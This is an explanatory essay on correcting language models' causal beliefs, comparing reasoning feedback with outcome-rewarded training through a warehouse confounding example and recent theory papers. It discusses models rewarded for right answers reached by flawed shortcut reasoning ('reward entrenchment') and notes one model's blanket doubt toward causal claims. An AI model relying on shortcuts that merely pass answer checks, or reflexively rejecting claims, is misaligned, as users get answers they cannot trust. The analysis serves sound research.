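# Correcting a model's causal beliefs: feedback on its reasoning compared with training on outcomes

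## Causal beliefs and the two kinds of feedback

People ask language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, questions about cause and effect, such as whether a drug will bring down a fever, why sales fell, or how closing a road would affect traffic. The model's answers imply a *causal belief*, which is a view of what causes what and what would happen if someone changed one of those things. This belief can be wrong even when the answer is right, which makes it hard to correct.

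Developers can try two broad kinds of feedback. *Outcome-based training* adjusts a model with a reward that depends only on the final answer. *Process-level feedback* is any signal about the reasoning, such as a mark against one step, a written critique, or a diagram of the correct causes for the model to learn from. How the two compare depends heavily on what each signal contains.

### The red shelves

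Half the packages in a warehouse sit near the loading dock and half sit further away. Near the dock, 90% of packages are on red shelves and the rest on blue ones. Further away only 10% are on red. Forklifts and hurried crews make the dock a rough place, so a package there falls with probability 0.7, against 0.1 elsewhere. The colour of the shelf does nothing. (The example adapts, with new numbers, one from Edward Chang's first version of Chang and Geng's *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026), a Stanford paper on correcting causal errors in language models.)

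The manager has a record of each package's shelf colour and of whether it fell, but nobody wrote down where it stood. Nine in ten packages on red shelves are near the dock, and one in ten on blue shelves, so the record will show:

P(fall | red) = 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.64

P(fall | blue) = 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.16

The vertical bar means "given that". Packages on red shelves fall four times as often, and the manager has every shelf painted blue, hoping that the overall fall rate of 0.4 will drop to 0.16. It stays where it was. Half the packages are still by the dock:

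P(fall | do(blue)) = 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.4

Painting everything red would have given the same result: P(fall | do(red)) = 0.4.

The "do" marks an *intervention*, meaning that somebody sets a variable externally, "overriding its natural causes" (*Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models*, 2025). The effect depends on what the manager physically does. Repainting a shelf where it stands changes only its colour. Carrying a package to an existing red shelf is a different intervention that does make the package more likely to fall, because most red shelves are by the dock.

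A *causal graph* represents such a situation as points joined by arrows from causes to effects. In the warehouse, one arrow runs from the dock to shelf colour and another from the dock to falls. The dock is a *confounder*, a common cause that makes two things vary together. The route colour ← dock → fall is called a *back-door path* because it starts with an arrow pointing into the supposed cause. It produces a correlation between colour and falls even if neither affects the other. Repainting the shelves removes the arrow from dock to colour, because the painter now decides the colour, and this removes the back-door path.

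Had the manager recorded location, the 0.4 would have been available without any paint. Judea Pearl is the computer scientist whose framework most of this literature uses. For a confounder Z that affects both X and Y, Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, gives the formula

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ_z P(Y | X, z) P(z)

The formula averages the fall rates for the chosen colour at each location, weighted by how common each location is overall. For red shelves, the rates are 0.7 and 0.1 and each location has a weight of 0.5, which gives 0.4. The ordinary conditional probability is 0.64 because it weights the same rates by how common each location is *among red shelves*, which is 0.9 and 0.1.

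The formula needs the right graph, and the manager's figures don't show which one that is. As Pearl points out, a graph's assumptions are in its missing arrows. Anyone who logs location can test whether colour really has no arrow to falls, because in that case red and blue shelves should have the same fall rate within each area. Without location, a rival graph with a single arrow from colour to falls fits the 0.64 and the 0.16 perfectly, and it predicts a drop to 0.16 after repainting. Ten more years of the same records would not distinguish the two graphs.

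### Three levels of causal question

Pearl sorts questions into three levels by the kind of information needed to answer them. *Association*, written P(Y | X), concerns what one can learn by watching, such as whether a package on a red shelf is more likely to fall, which it is. *Intervention*, written P(Y | do(X)), concerns the effect of an action, such as whether repainting the shelves will reduce falls, which it will not. A *counterfactual* concerns a case whose outcome is known, such as whether a package that fell from a red shelf would have fallen from a blue one in the same spot. In the warehouse it certainly would have, since colour plays no part. The interventional probability for blue shelves is only 0.4 because it covers packages in general, whereas the counterfactual takes into account that this package fell.

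Pearl's rule is that answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one. The manager's mistake was to answer an intervention question from association data, an error that Chang and Geng call *rung collapse* when a language model makes it. Intervention data is likewise not enough to answer a counterfactual question, such as whether a package that fell near the dock would also have fallen in the quiet area. Even if the manager ran a perfect experiment on location and confirmed the probabilities of 0.7 by the dock and 0.1 in the quiet area, the probability that this package would also have fallen in the quiet area could lie anywhere between 0 and 1 in 7. It is 1 in 7 if every package that would fall in the quiet area would also fall by the dock, and 0 if no package would fall in both places.

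*Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) restates the levels as seeing, doing and imagining, and pairs the lower two with kinds of machine learning. Seeing goes with learning from a fixed data set, and doing goes with "multi-armed bandits", programs that try out actions and learn from the rewards. A language model in outcome-based training also acts and collects rewards, but when the task is to answer a written question, its only action is writing the answer, so it doesn't learn about shelves by acting on them. The reward depends on whether the answer matches the answer key, so anything the model learns about shelves has to come through whoever wrote the key. A program that can move packages and see what falls is in a better position to learn about causes.

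Pearl also wrote in 2018 that no learning machine then in operation could answer questions about interventions it had not encountered before. Language models complicate this claim because their training text includes secondhand information about interventions, such as reports of experiments and plain statements that one thing does or doesn't cause another. A model may well get the repainting question right because its training text described something similar. We would still not know how it would answer about the next warehouse.

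### What a model's causal belief is

A causal belief, in the sense used here, is a disposition that shows in a pattern of answers. The model may also store a small graph of the warehouse, but the term doesn't require one. We can ask the model whether repainting will help, what happens if the crew moves half the dock packages to the back, and whether red shelves will see many falls in a new building where they all stand at the far end. If it answers "no", "fewer falls" and "no", it has the right belief for practical purposes, while answers of "yes", "no change" and "yes" show that it treats the colour as the cause.

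A single answer is much weaker evidence of what a model believes. A model that thinks staff paint shelves red *because* packages keep falling from them would probably also answer, "No, repainting won't help." If the manager asks which shelves to check first for fallen packages, "the red ones" is correct whether the model holds the right causal belief or the wrong one. A correct answer that comes from an incorrect causal belief is a *spurious success*. A model may also give conflicting answers, denying that paint has any effect in one conversation and recommending repainting in the next. It then has no settled belief to correct, and one can only count how often it gives each answer.

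Chang and Geng use an explicit graph with a confidence weight on each arrow. They store the graph outside the language model, and the surrounding software revises it as evidence comes in. The graph is a useful record of a hypothesis, but it is not evidence that the model itself contains anything like it.

### Five signals on one wrong answer

Suppose the manager asks a model whether painting every shelf blue will reduce falls. The model writes out its reasoning, called the *reasoning trace*, and then answers yes. It reasons that packages on red shelves fall four times as often, so red shelves make packages fall, so blue paint will reduce falls. The first step is true, but the second is an error, and the conclusion depends on it.

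| Feedback | What it adds | What its giver must know |
|---|---|---|
| A reward of 0 (1 for a correct answer) | The final answer is wrong | The correct answer |
| "Are you sure?" | Nothing about whether the answer is right | Nothing |
| "That was wrong" | The final answer is wrong | The correct answer |
| A label on the faulty step | The error lies in the move from "fall more often" to "make packages fall" | How to judge a step of causal reasoning |
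| A critique naming the dock | Why that move fails, and which common cause explains the pattern | Something about the warehouse, or a lucky guess |

The reward is a single bit. Because the question was yes-or-no, that bit reveals the correct answer but not the reason for it. The model could now attribute the danger to the dock. It could conclude that staff paint the trouble spots red. It could even keep believing that red shelves are dangerous, but add that old stacking habits will cancel out the effect of the new paint. All three changes lead the model to answer "no", which would earn a reward of 1.

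A statement such as "That was wrong" is an *error cue*, which gives the model the same bit of information in words. The model can respond by switching its answer from yes to no and changing nothing else, so a corrected answer to a yes-or-no question is weak evidence of a corrected belief.

Chang and Geng use the prompt "Are you sure this is correct? Please re-evaluate the causal link critically" as their comparison condition and call it outcome-only feedback. That name is misleading, because the wording is the same after a right answer as after a wrong one and so carries no information about the outcome. It does direct attention to the causal link, and a model may treat it as a hint that the answer is wrong, since people seldom ask this about an answer they are happy with. In the main experiment, it is compared with a prompt that tells the model it "previously evaluated a claim incorrectly"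 and then supplies a critique. A difference in results could therefore come from the error cue, the critique, or both. The paper reports further experiments that separate the two effects.

Marking the middle step as wrong rules out any repair that keeps that step, but it doesn't supply a replacement. People can write such labels by hand, or a *process reward model*, a second model that learns to score each step, can produce them in bulk. Chang and Geng claim that process reward models check consistency from step to step and cannot detect rung collapse. This seems too strong as a general claim. Labellers who know the difference between correlation and cause would mark "so red shelves make packages fall" as an error, and a scoring model could learn from enough such marks. Other labellers might well miss the error because the sentence reads smoothly.

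The critique contains the most, and it can also go wrong in more ways. A critic who has never seen the warehouse could just as easily blame heavy packages, and a model that accepts this has swapped one false belief for another. A *label-free critique*, which its author writes from the question and the reasoning trace without access to the correct answer, is especially exposed to the problem. A critic who does have the answer creates a different difficulty, because a critique explaining that the dock is responsible and the paint is irrelevant has handed over the conclusion along with the reason. The model may simply repeat it. (A fuller signal still is the correct causal graph, given to the model as something to reproduce. Its author has to know every arrow in advance.)

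### Changing the conversation or changing the model

If the manager types the critique into the conversation, it becomes part of the text the model works from, and the next reply may well be better. But the critique doesn't change the model's *weights*, the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine how the model responds to any text. A new conversation about another warehouse won't include the critique, so the model can give its old answer again.

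In the usual form of outcome-based training, the model writes many answers, and the training software adjusts the weights to make rewarded answers and the reasoning that preceded them more likely. When a program checks the answers, the method is called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR). The effects persist across conversations and extend to questions that nobody anticipated during training. Some of these effects can be bad, because an answer that succeeds for the wrong reasons earns the same reward as a sound one.

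Chang and Geng keep the weights of their language models frozen. Their design can carry a lesson from one task to the next by storing the external graph and a log of past predictions and outcomes, and supplying them to the model again. The correction lasts as long as the software keeps supplying this material. Chang and Geng contrast their approach with methods that update weights, and they leave training a language model on their signal to future work.

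The content of feedback is a separate choice from whether to use it in conversation or in training. Somebody can type "wrong" into a conversation, and a training program can use step labels or critiques to change a model's weights. Evidence that critiques work in conversation therefore doesn't show that they work in training, and it is even weaker evidence that outcome rewards fail, since those act over many examples. One bit of feedback about one warehouse carries very little information, but ten thousand bits about ten thousand warehouses could carry a lot, provided that in some of them the red shelves are far from the dock, so that a model that blames the paint keeps getting answers wrong. If the red shelves are always by the dock and the questions only ask where packages fall, training can keep rewarding the wrong belief indefinitely.

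Suppose a model answers as though red paint made packages in a warehouse fall. To compare feedback on its answers with feedback on its reasoning, we need to know which more reliably gets the model to answer correctly about interventions the feedback never mentioned, in that warehouse and in others, without spoiling answers that were already right. Counting right answers after each kind of feedback doesn't settle this. If the claim is that the model has learned something, we also need to check whether the improvement remains after the feedback stops.

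## What theory says about learning causes from rewarded answers

A reward for the final answer can correct a causal belief only if a different belief would have earned a different reward. Chang and Geng build on a theorem about the limits of passive observation to argue that different beliefs often earn the same reward. Two other theoretical papers seem to support the opposite conclusion. Most of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about the questions and the data.

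### The Causal Hierarchy Theorem

The warehouse manager couldn't choose between two causal graphs because both fitted every record. Bareinboim, Correa, Ibeling and Icard proved in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (2022) that this is the normal situation. Their Causal Hierarchy Theorem says that complete knowledge at one of Pearl's three levels almost always leaves some question at the next level open. Even someone who knew every association exactly, with no sampling error, still couldn't answer every question about interventions. Exceptions exist, but they require such exact coincidences among the probabilities that a system drawn at random has zero probability of being one.

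Richens and Everitt (2024) write in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an oracle answering every observational question is almost always insufficient to answer *all* interventional ones. It may be enough to answer some, as Pearl's formula shows for cases where the graph is already known.

The theorem is about data, so applying it to outcome-based training requires assuming that rewards carry only associations. This is true of a reward for predicting which packages will fall. But if the question is whether repainting will help, the correct answer is a fact about an intervention, so rewarding a model for matching it provides a little of the information that, under the theorem, the model could not get from associations alone.

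### Two traces with the same reward

Chang (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, the first version of Chang and Geng's paper, defines rung collapse formally. A question Q_j needs information from level j. The model answers it with a calculation f on information from a lower level i, and the correct calculation g gives something else:

Answer(Q_j) = f(P_i) ≠ g(P_j)

Chang and Geng then argue that neither of the usual stages of training removes the problem.

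In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word of a large body of text. That text includes reports of experiments, which will differ depending on whether X causes Y or a hidden C causes both. The training loss can therefore differ between these two systems even when they produce the same P(Y | X). One argument is that the same P(Y | X) means the same loss, and so the same gradient (the direction in which training moves the weights). This holds for causal structures that nobody has written about, and Chang's first version limits the claim in roughly this way.

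The second stage is reinforcement learning on answers. The reward R compares the model's answer with the key. Suppose trace τ₁ reasons from a correlation, trace τ₂ reasons properly about the intervention, and both end in the same answer. Then R(τ₁) = R(τ₂). The standard update, called the policy gradient, is

∇J = E[R · ∇ log π(τ)]

where π(τ) is the probability that the model writes trace τ and J is the expected reward. The update makes each sampled trace more likely in proportion to its reward. It therefore strengthens both traces, and nothing in it favours τ₂. Chang and Geng call this *reward entrenchment*: rewards for correct answers reinforce an incorrect causal model.

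A small calculation suggests that the effect can be worse than equal treatment. Say the model writes the shortcut trace 60% of the time, the sound trace 20% of the time, and some third trace with a wrong answer in the remaining 20%. The expected reward is 0.8. In the simplest version, the model has one adjustable score per trace and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax, the formula by which language models choose words. Each score then moves in proportion to π(τ) × (R(τ) − J). For the shortcut that is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, and for the sound trace it is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The shortcut gains three times as fast merely because the model was already using it more. Once every answer is right, the updates stop and the model keeps whatever mixture it has. (Some update rules cancel the head start and hold the two traces at three to one. That still does nothing for the sound one.)

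### When the two beliefs give different answers

All of this assumes that the two traces end in the same answer, which may be true for one question but not across a whole training set. Let q be the share of questions on which the two kinds of reasoning give different answers. If the answer key is correct, the sound reasoning earns an average reward of 1, while the shortcut earns 1 − q.

With q = 0.1 and the same starting mixture, the expected reward drops to 0.74. Both traces earn more than this average, so both scores rise at first. The shortcut's rises by 0.6 × (0.9 − 0.74) = 0.096 and the sound trace's by 0.2 × (1 − 0.74) = 0.052, so the shortcut still gains more. As the wrong answers become rarer, the average reward climbs above 0.9 and the shortcut's score begins to fall. When only the two traces are left, each update raises the sound trace's score by an amount proportional to q × π(τ₁)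 × π(τ₂) and lowers the shortcut's by the same amount. With enough updates, the sound trace ends up with nearly all the probability. If q = 0, the scores stop changing once only these two traces are left.

This assumes that the model sometimes writes the sound trace, since training can't reward a trace that never appears. It also assumes that the model reasons the same way on every question. A real language model can tell questions apart, so it could learn to answer "no" whenever someone mentions repainting and still use the shortcut everywhere else. An answer reward works against any belief or rule of thumb that disagrees with the answer key on some rewarded question, but one that always agrees with the key can survive.

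By Chang's definition, an answer that shows rung collapse differs from the correct answer, so an accurate key gives it a reward of 0. Spurious success requires a correct answer, so no single answer can show both, and reward entrenchment is a risk only where rung collapse, as defined, has not happened. CausalT5K, the set of test questions that Chang and Geng use, consists of cases in which the correlational answer is deliberately wrong. Training on answers to such questions would discourage correlational reasoning every time. We should worry instead about training sets in which shortcuts usually give the correct answer.

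### Epistemic regret

Chang and Geng's remedy adds two terms to the ordinary loss:

L(G_t) = L_task(Y, Y*) + λ R_ep(t) + μ L_con(G_t)

G_t is the learner's explicit causal graph at episode t. L_task is the error in the answer, L_con keeps the graph well formed (above all, free of loops), and λ and μ set how much each added term counts. R_ep is the *epistemic regret*, the distance between what the graph predicts about an intervention and what is true:

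R_ep(t) = D_KL( P̂(Y | do(X), G_t) ‖ P(Y | do(X), G*) )

G* is the true graph. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. To compute it, take the logarithm of predicted over true probability for each possible outcome, then average these logarithms using the predicted probabilities as weights. It is zero when the distributions match and positive when they don't. A graph that predicts a fall rate of 0.16 after repainting, where the truth is 0.4, has a regret of

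0.16 ln(0.16/0.4) + 0.84 ln(0.84/0.6) ≈ 0.136

Under spurious success, L_task is 0 because the answer is right, but the graph is still wrong about at least one intervention. (If it predicted them all correctly, Chang and Geng would count it as equivalent to the true graph.) The divergence for the mispredicted intervention is positive, so the total loss is at least λR_ep > 0, and the learner can still reduce it after L_task has reached zero.

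Chang and Geng then conclude that the gradient can't be zero either, so the graph must keep moving toward the truth. That doesn't follow, because a function can be positive and flat at the same point. The published algorithm also doesn't follow a gradient. For each arrow in a hypothesis, it counts the log entries that support the arrow (s) and those that refute it (r), and computes s/(s + r), with a tiny constant to avoid division by zero. It deletes the arrow if the result is below one threshold and strengthens it if the result is above another. This may well work, but the lemma about gradients doesn't show that it does. Chang and Geng also prove that the deletion step meets several postulates from AGM, a classical theory of rational belief change. For example, deleting an arrow removes that arrow and adds no others. This shows that deletions are orderly, but they can still be wrong if the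 evidence in the log is bad.

The learner doesn't know G*, so it can't calculate the true distribution and has to act and see what happens. Chang and Geng prove that a physical action counts as do(X = x) under two conditions. The agent's control signal alone must determine X, regardless of X's usual causes, and the action must leave every other mechanism unchanged. A robot that paints shelves red because they are near the dock fails the first condition, so its data are as confounded as the manager's.

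Epistemic regret therefore compares a predicted result with an observed one, so it is an outcome signal in the everyday sense. A trainer could give a model much the same information by rewarding it for predicting the results of experiments, without ever looking at a reasoning trace. Epistemic regret differs from an ordinary answer reward mainly in which outcomes count.

### How many interventions it takes

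Chang and Geng give a bound on the number of interventions the learner needs. Set X to some value N times, independently, and record how often each outcome occurs. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that one of these frequencies misses the true probability by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2Nε²). Adding this up over the |Y| possible outcomes, and asking for a total of at most δ, gives

N ≥ (1/2ε²) ln(2|Y|/δ)

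For a yes-or-no outcome with ε = δ = 0.05, that is 200 × ln 80 ≈ 876.4, or 877 interventions for one setting of X. Comparing two settings takes twice as many. Halving ε raises the number per setting to 3,506, whereas halving δ instead adds only 139.

The bound is loose for yes-or-no outcomes because it counts the same error twice, once in the probability of "yes" and once in the probability of "no". Counting it once reduces the number of interventions from 877 to 738. A learner also often needs much less precision. To decide between fall rates of 0.16 and 0.4, it can tolerate an error of almost 0.12, for which the original formula gives only 153 interventions.

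The bound assumes stable conditions and independent trials. Chang and Geng acknowledge that their experiments across episodes break this assumption, since the learner's strategy changes. The bound also covers only the effect of X on Y. Recovering a whole graph requires interventions on enough of the variables and no effects that exactly cancel each other. There is no matching bound for a learner trained on answers, so we can't conclude from the 877 figure that either signal needs less data than the other.

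### The separation theorem and its simulation

Chang and Geng's *separation theorem* compares two learners in a system where a hidden variable C causes both X and Y, and X has no effect on Y. The outcome-only learner receives pairs of X and Y values. As with the warehouse records, no number of these pairs can rule out a causal arrow from X to Y. Predicting Y from a graph with this false arrow also earns as much reward as predicting it from the true graph.

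The other learner, which they call RLER, extends their method across episodes. It logs what happened when it set X itself, and in these records the distribution of Y is the same whatever the value of X. A trace that includes an arrow from X to Y implies that the distribution should change with X. After repeated mismatches, the learner searches for a hidden common cause and removes the false arrow. It can learn that X and Y have a hidden common cause, but it can't discover what that cause, C, is.

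In this theorem, "outcome-only" describes a learner that never sets X, but reinforcement learners commonly do set variables. If one chose X at random and received Y as its reward, it would find the same average reward for every value of X. This would give it the evidence against an arrow from X to Y that the theorem assumes it lacks.

The simulation has the same weakness. It uses a linear system with normally distributed noise and runs for 500 episodes with each of 20 random seeds. Chang and Geng label the outcome-only learner RLVR.

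| | RLVR | RLER |
|---|---|---|
| Records results of interventions | No | Yes |
| Final belief in X → Y (false) | 0.989 | 0.015 |
| Final belief in C → X (true) | 0.300 | 0.990 |
| Final belief in C → Y (true) | 0.300 | 0.990 |
| Accuracy of the causal model | 0.204 | 0.988 |
| Cumulative regret (lower is better) | 349.2 | 8.8 |

The better-performing learner had interventional data and the other did not. The two beliefs at 0.300 vary by 0.000 across the 20 seeds, which suggests that they never moved from their starting value. If so, the RLVR learner had no way to learn about C.

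A fairer design would vary the data and the learning rule separately. One arm would give the outcome learner the same interventions and reward it for predicting their results, and another would give the epistemic learner only passive records. The simulation has neither arm, though by the theorem's logic the epistemic learner should also fail on passive records. The simulation's one informative variant, an RLER learner whose epistemic state is reset, ended with a cumulative regret of 67.0. Carrying evidence from one episode to the next therefore accounts for about 58 of the 340 points of regret separating the two main learners, and the other 282 come from something else.

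The theorem also doesn't explain the RLVR learner's near-certainty, because it implies only that the learner can't exclude the false arrow. A learner that weighed both graphs evenly on the same pairs would have stayed undecided, so the 0.989 must come from the simulation's particular update rule.

None of this involves a language model. Chang and Geng accept that the theorem's conditions don't hold when the only actions are written answers. They present the simulation as support for the theorem and their language-model experiments as evidence about critiques.

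### Choices that reveal a causal model

Richens and Everitt, both at Google DeepMind, conclude that an agent must have learned a causal model if it performs well under a great many changes to its environment. By this they mean that someone who could query the agent's choices could reconstruct the causal graph and its probabilities.

The result applies to an agent that makes a single decision, with a known scoring rule, in an environment whose variables each take finitely many values. The task must be *unmediated*, meaning that the decision doesn't influence the variables that determine its score. Answering a written question about a warehouse is unmediated because the answer doesn't affect the warehouse, but steering a forklift there is not, because it can move the packages. The best decision must also depend on how the environment behaves, or there would be nothing to learn. The result holds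 for almost all environments that meet these conditions, with finely tuned exceptions.

The demanding assumption is that the agent chooses optimally after every *local intervention* on any variable in the environment, and after every random mixture of such interventions. A local intervention sets a variable to a fixed value, or changes its value by a rule that doesn't depend on the other variables. The agent knows which change was made but can't retrain afterwards.

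Mixtures matter because they make decisions flip. Say the agent has to bet on whether Y will happen, and the true value of P(Y | do(x)) is 0.4. We tell it that with probability p somebody will set X to x, and that otherwise somebody will make Y happen outright. The chance of Y is then

0.4p + (1 − p)

which is above one half as long as p is below 5/6. An optimal agent switches its bet from yes to no at exactly that point, and an observer who finds the switch can work back to 0.4. An agent that took the probability to be 0.16 would switch at about 0.6. For any p between 0.6 and 5/6 the two agents place opposite bets, so a reward for the bet alone is enough to separate them. A well-chosen series of such bets pins down the probability. By varying mixtures over all the variables, Richens and Everitt recover the graph of everything that influences the score, including parts the agent never observes.

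The result extends to agents that fall slightly short of the best possible score. Errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to the shortfall, and the recovered model may omit weak arrows. The converse is also proven: an accurate causal model is sufficient for choosing well after these changes.

This result is consistent with Chang and Geng's because it concerns an agent that has already passed a very large test, and doesn't guarantee that training will produce one. Richens and Everitt write that rewards across many environments create an incentive to learn a causal model, but that a simple reward signal may not be sufficient, and that no agent can learn the model if the training data don't identify it. Their example is a classifier that has to keep working after the mix of labels or features shifts. It needs to know whether the labels cause the features, and even unlimited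 labelled examples from the original setting aren't generally enough to determine this.

Chang and Geng's outcome learner collects rewards in one unchanging system, while Richens and Everitt's agent copes with every possible local change. The variety in a real training set lies somewhere between the two. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer changes would still reveal part of the causal structure, but they don't prove it. They also expect their result to extend to tasks in which decisions do affect the environment. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a follow-up on this case, *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*.

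The causal model in their theorem is a pattern in the agent's choices, much like a causal belief in the sense used here. The theorem doesn't cover what the agent writes before it chooses, so a model could make every choice correctly and still produce a reasoning trace full of mistakes.

### Recovering step feedback from totals

Even where answers contain enough information, step-by-step feedback might let a model learn from far fewer examples, but *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that under certain conditions this saving is limited. A learner that receives only the total reward needs more examples by at most a factor that grows polynomially, not exponentially, with the number of reasoning steps.

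In their set-up, each step h has a state s_h, an action a_h and a true reward r*(s_h, a_h). Process data include every step's reward. Outcome data include only the sum, R = Σ r*(s_h, a_h). The learner looks for a step-reward function r̂ whose sums come closest to the observed totals, uses it to fill in the missing step rewards, and carries on with any standard method. It is a bit like working out the price of each item in a shop from a pile of receipts that show only the totals. With n recorded sequences and K candidate reward functions, the error in the estimated value of any policy π is, with probability at least 1 − δ and up to a constant,

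|J_r̂(π) − J(π)| ≲ H^(3/2) √( C log(K/δ) / n )

J(π) is the policy's true expected total, and J_r̂(π) is the estimate. C measures coverage as the largest ratio between how often π reaches any given state and action and how often the policy that produced the data did.

The advance is that C is a ratio for single steps. A naive analysis uses the same ratio for whole sequences, which can be far larger. For example, if a sequence has 20 steps with two options each, the data come from coin flips, and the policy always makes one particular choice at each step, the ratio for whole sequences is 2²⁰, over a million. For single steps it is 2, provided that the state keeps no record of earlier choices. The proof requires that what happens after a state doesn't depend on the route to it. Errors in the first part of a sequence then can't reliably cancel errors in the second part, so widely varying errors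 early on would show up in the totals.

A language model's state is all the text so far, so it doesn't lose earlier choices in this way. The single-step ratio therefore grows to match the one for whole sequences, as Jia and colleagues note for models that generate text word by word. Standard guarantees for process feedback depend on the same coverage, so the comparison still holds formally, but both guarantees are then weak. The theorem also requires the candidate functions to include the true one, and it covers only data collected in advance. Jia and colleagues leave open the case of a learner that generates new data as it trains, which is how RLVR usually works.

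For causal beliefs, the assumption that matters most is that the outcome reward equals the sum of the true step rewards. Spurious success, where a trace reaches the right answer despite a bad causal inference, violates this assumption. If each of three steps is worth a third of a mark and the middle one is wrong, the steps add up to two thirds, but the answer reward is 1. When Jia and colleagues introduce process supervision, they mention that it can correct a mistake in the middle of such a trace, but their formal model excludes these cases. The model compares two ways of delivering the same information, so it can't show that step feedback is unnecessary when the steps contain information that the answer lacks.

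Even where the assumption holds, the guarantee applies to the value of whole policies. The fitted function can score one step too high and the next too low by the same amount without changing the total. These errors are harmless when choosing a policy, but they are a serious problem for anyone trying to find out which causal step was wrong.

Jia and colleagues also examine a popular way of labelling steps without human labellers, which is to let the model finish a partial trace many times and record how often the answer comes out right. They prove that using a step's *advantage* (the expected final reward after taking it minus the average from that point) as the step reward leads to the same best policy as the original reward. Using the expected final reward without the subtraction, known as the Q-function, can lead to a policy that falls short by at least a third of a mark in their example.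 Both quantities are calculated entirely from answer rewards, so even though the labels are attached to reasoning steps, a correlational shortcut that reliably ends in correct answers will get a good label, just as it would under feedback on answers.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) compares step labels with final-answer labels for training a *verifier*, a program that judges finished traces, to identify whether a trace reaches the right answer. A trace that does so through a false causal belief counts as a success, so this framework can measure how much step labels help with predicting answers, but not how much they help with causal beliefs.

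### Possibility and efficiency

If a correct causal belief and an incorrect one give the same answer to every question that training rewards, no amount of reward on those questions can distinguish them. Feedback on reasoning can, by labelling the faulty step, as long as the labeller knows better than the model. The result of a relevant experiment can also distinguish them, as can a single new question on which the beliefs disagree, if training repeats it often enough and the answer key is right. Feedback on reasoning is therefore one of several ways to supply information that the current rewards don't contain.

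When the beliefs already give different answers to some rewarded questions, feedback on reasoning is more efficient than training on outcomes. If the beliefs disagree on 1% of questions drawn at random, it takes 299 questions to have a 95% chance of including at least one disagreement. If they disagree on 10%, it takes 29. A competent labeller could mark the bad step in the first trace that contains it. Training on outcomes would need many more than one disagreement to change a habit, particularly if the model initially favours the shortcut, as in the calculation with q = 0.1. None of these theorems gives the length of that delay for a language model.

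Which advantage applies probably depends on how specific the belief is. A general habit, such as failing to look for a common cause, affects answers about medicine, sales, traffic and many other subjects, so a broad training set is likely to include some questions that the model gets wrong because of it. A false belief about one drug affects only questions about that drug, and training may never include one where the belief leads to a wrong answer.

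## How a change in a causal belief is measured

A causal belief is a pattern across many answers, but most correction experiments ask a model one question, give it feedback, and ask the same question again. Some also score the model's written reasoning. Both scores can improve while the belief stays the same, and how easily that happens depends first on the test questions.

### CLadder and CausalT5K

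In 2023, Zhijing Jin and colleagues released CLadder, a set of questions covering Pearl's three levels. They built it from *structural causal models*, which are sets of rules that determine each variable's value from its causes and chance. Anyone who has the rules can calculate the correct answer to each question.

A question of this type about the warehouse would state that the dock affects both shelf colour and falls, give the probabilities, and ask whether painting every shelf red would lead to more falls than painting every shelf blue. The answer is no, but a model that relies on the correlation will answer yes. A model that accounts for the confounder but makes an arithmetic error might also answer yes. Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLMs Struggle to Balance Reasoning and World Knowledge in Causal Narrative Understanding* that CLadder can mix up these two kinds of failure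 because it requires probability calculations.

CausalT5K uses stories instead of numbers. Forty graduate students at Stanford put together its 5,000 cases, and Chang and Geng use 1,360 of its intervention questions in their correction experiments. In one scenario, set in the United States during Prohibition, historians notice that areas with strong enforcement have fewer documented criminal organisations, while in other areas the surviving networks grew. The model has to judge the claim that Prohibition caused organised criminal networks to expand. The listed answer is no, because the records mostly cover the networks that survived (*survivorship bias*). Each scenario comes with a short explanation of why the claim fails, which the experimenters can later give to the model as a critique.

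According to the first version of Chang's paper, the correct answer to all 1,360 questions is "no". A model that rejected every causal claim, even the claim that smoking causes lung cancer, would therefore get full marks. Chang also counts every "yes" as rung collapse, whatever reasoning led to it, so the "collapse rate" is the rate of wrong answers.

This makes the ranking of models hard to interpret. In that version, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrongly accepted 17.3% of the claims, GPT-5.2 accepted 3.7%, and a version of Claude accepted 0.9%. Chang examined the cases that only Claude got right and found a habit of "systematic doubt". Asked whether cars caused suburbs to grow, Claude granted that they played an important role and then listed what the scenario hadn't established, whereas GPT-5.2 said yes. Claude's doubt could reflect careful causal judgement or a general reluctance to endorse causal claims,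 and both would score equally well on a test where the correct answer is always no.

Some of the labels are also doubtful. Chang flags three for review, all of which every model got "wrong". In one of them, a cap on grain prices leads merchants to cut their shipments, and shortages and riots follow. The key denies that the cap caused the shortage, while its own explanation describes how it did. Two more cases that every model failed have a similar problem, though Chang doesn't flag them. In one, a student's quiz scores improve after an unusually bad result and a new study app. The student suspects *regression to the mean*, the tendency of extreme scores to be followed by more ordinary ones, and doubts that the app helped. The models agreed with the student. The key marks them wrong, on the grounds that a single before-and-after comparison can't establish the app's effect, which is close to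 what the student was saying. (Chang's defence is that nobody has established regression to the mean as the cause either.)

Three flagged labels out of 1,360 is 0.22%, and Chang and Geng think the true share of bad labels might be 1–2%. Even a share this small matters in correction experiments, because they use only the questions that a model got wrong, and a model with good judgement will be marked wrong on the mislabelled ones. Two per cent of 1,360 is 27, so in the worst case more than half of GPT-5.2's roughly 50 wrong answers would be errors in the answer key. Claude had about 12 wrong answers, including the three flagged cases.

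When the key is wrong, a recovery can replace a true belief with a false one. One scenario attributes the German hyperinflation of the 1920s to the government's monetary policy. All six models agreed, but the key's answer is no, because the analysis includes only a government that survived the reparations crisis. Chang concedes that the mechanism is real and calls the models' reasoning incomplete rather than wrong. All six switched to no after reading the key's explanation, and each switch counts as a recovery. Someone who thinks that printing money did cause the hyperinflation would say that the critique led six models to give up a true belief.

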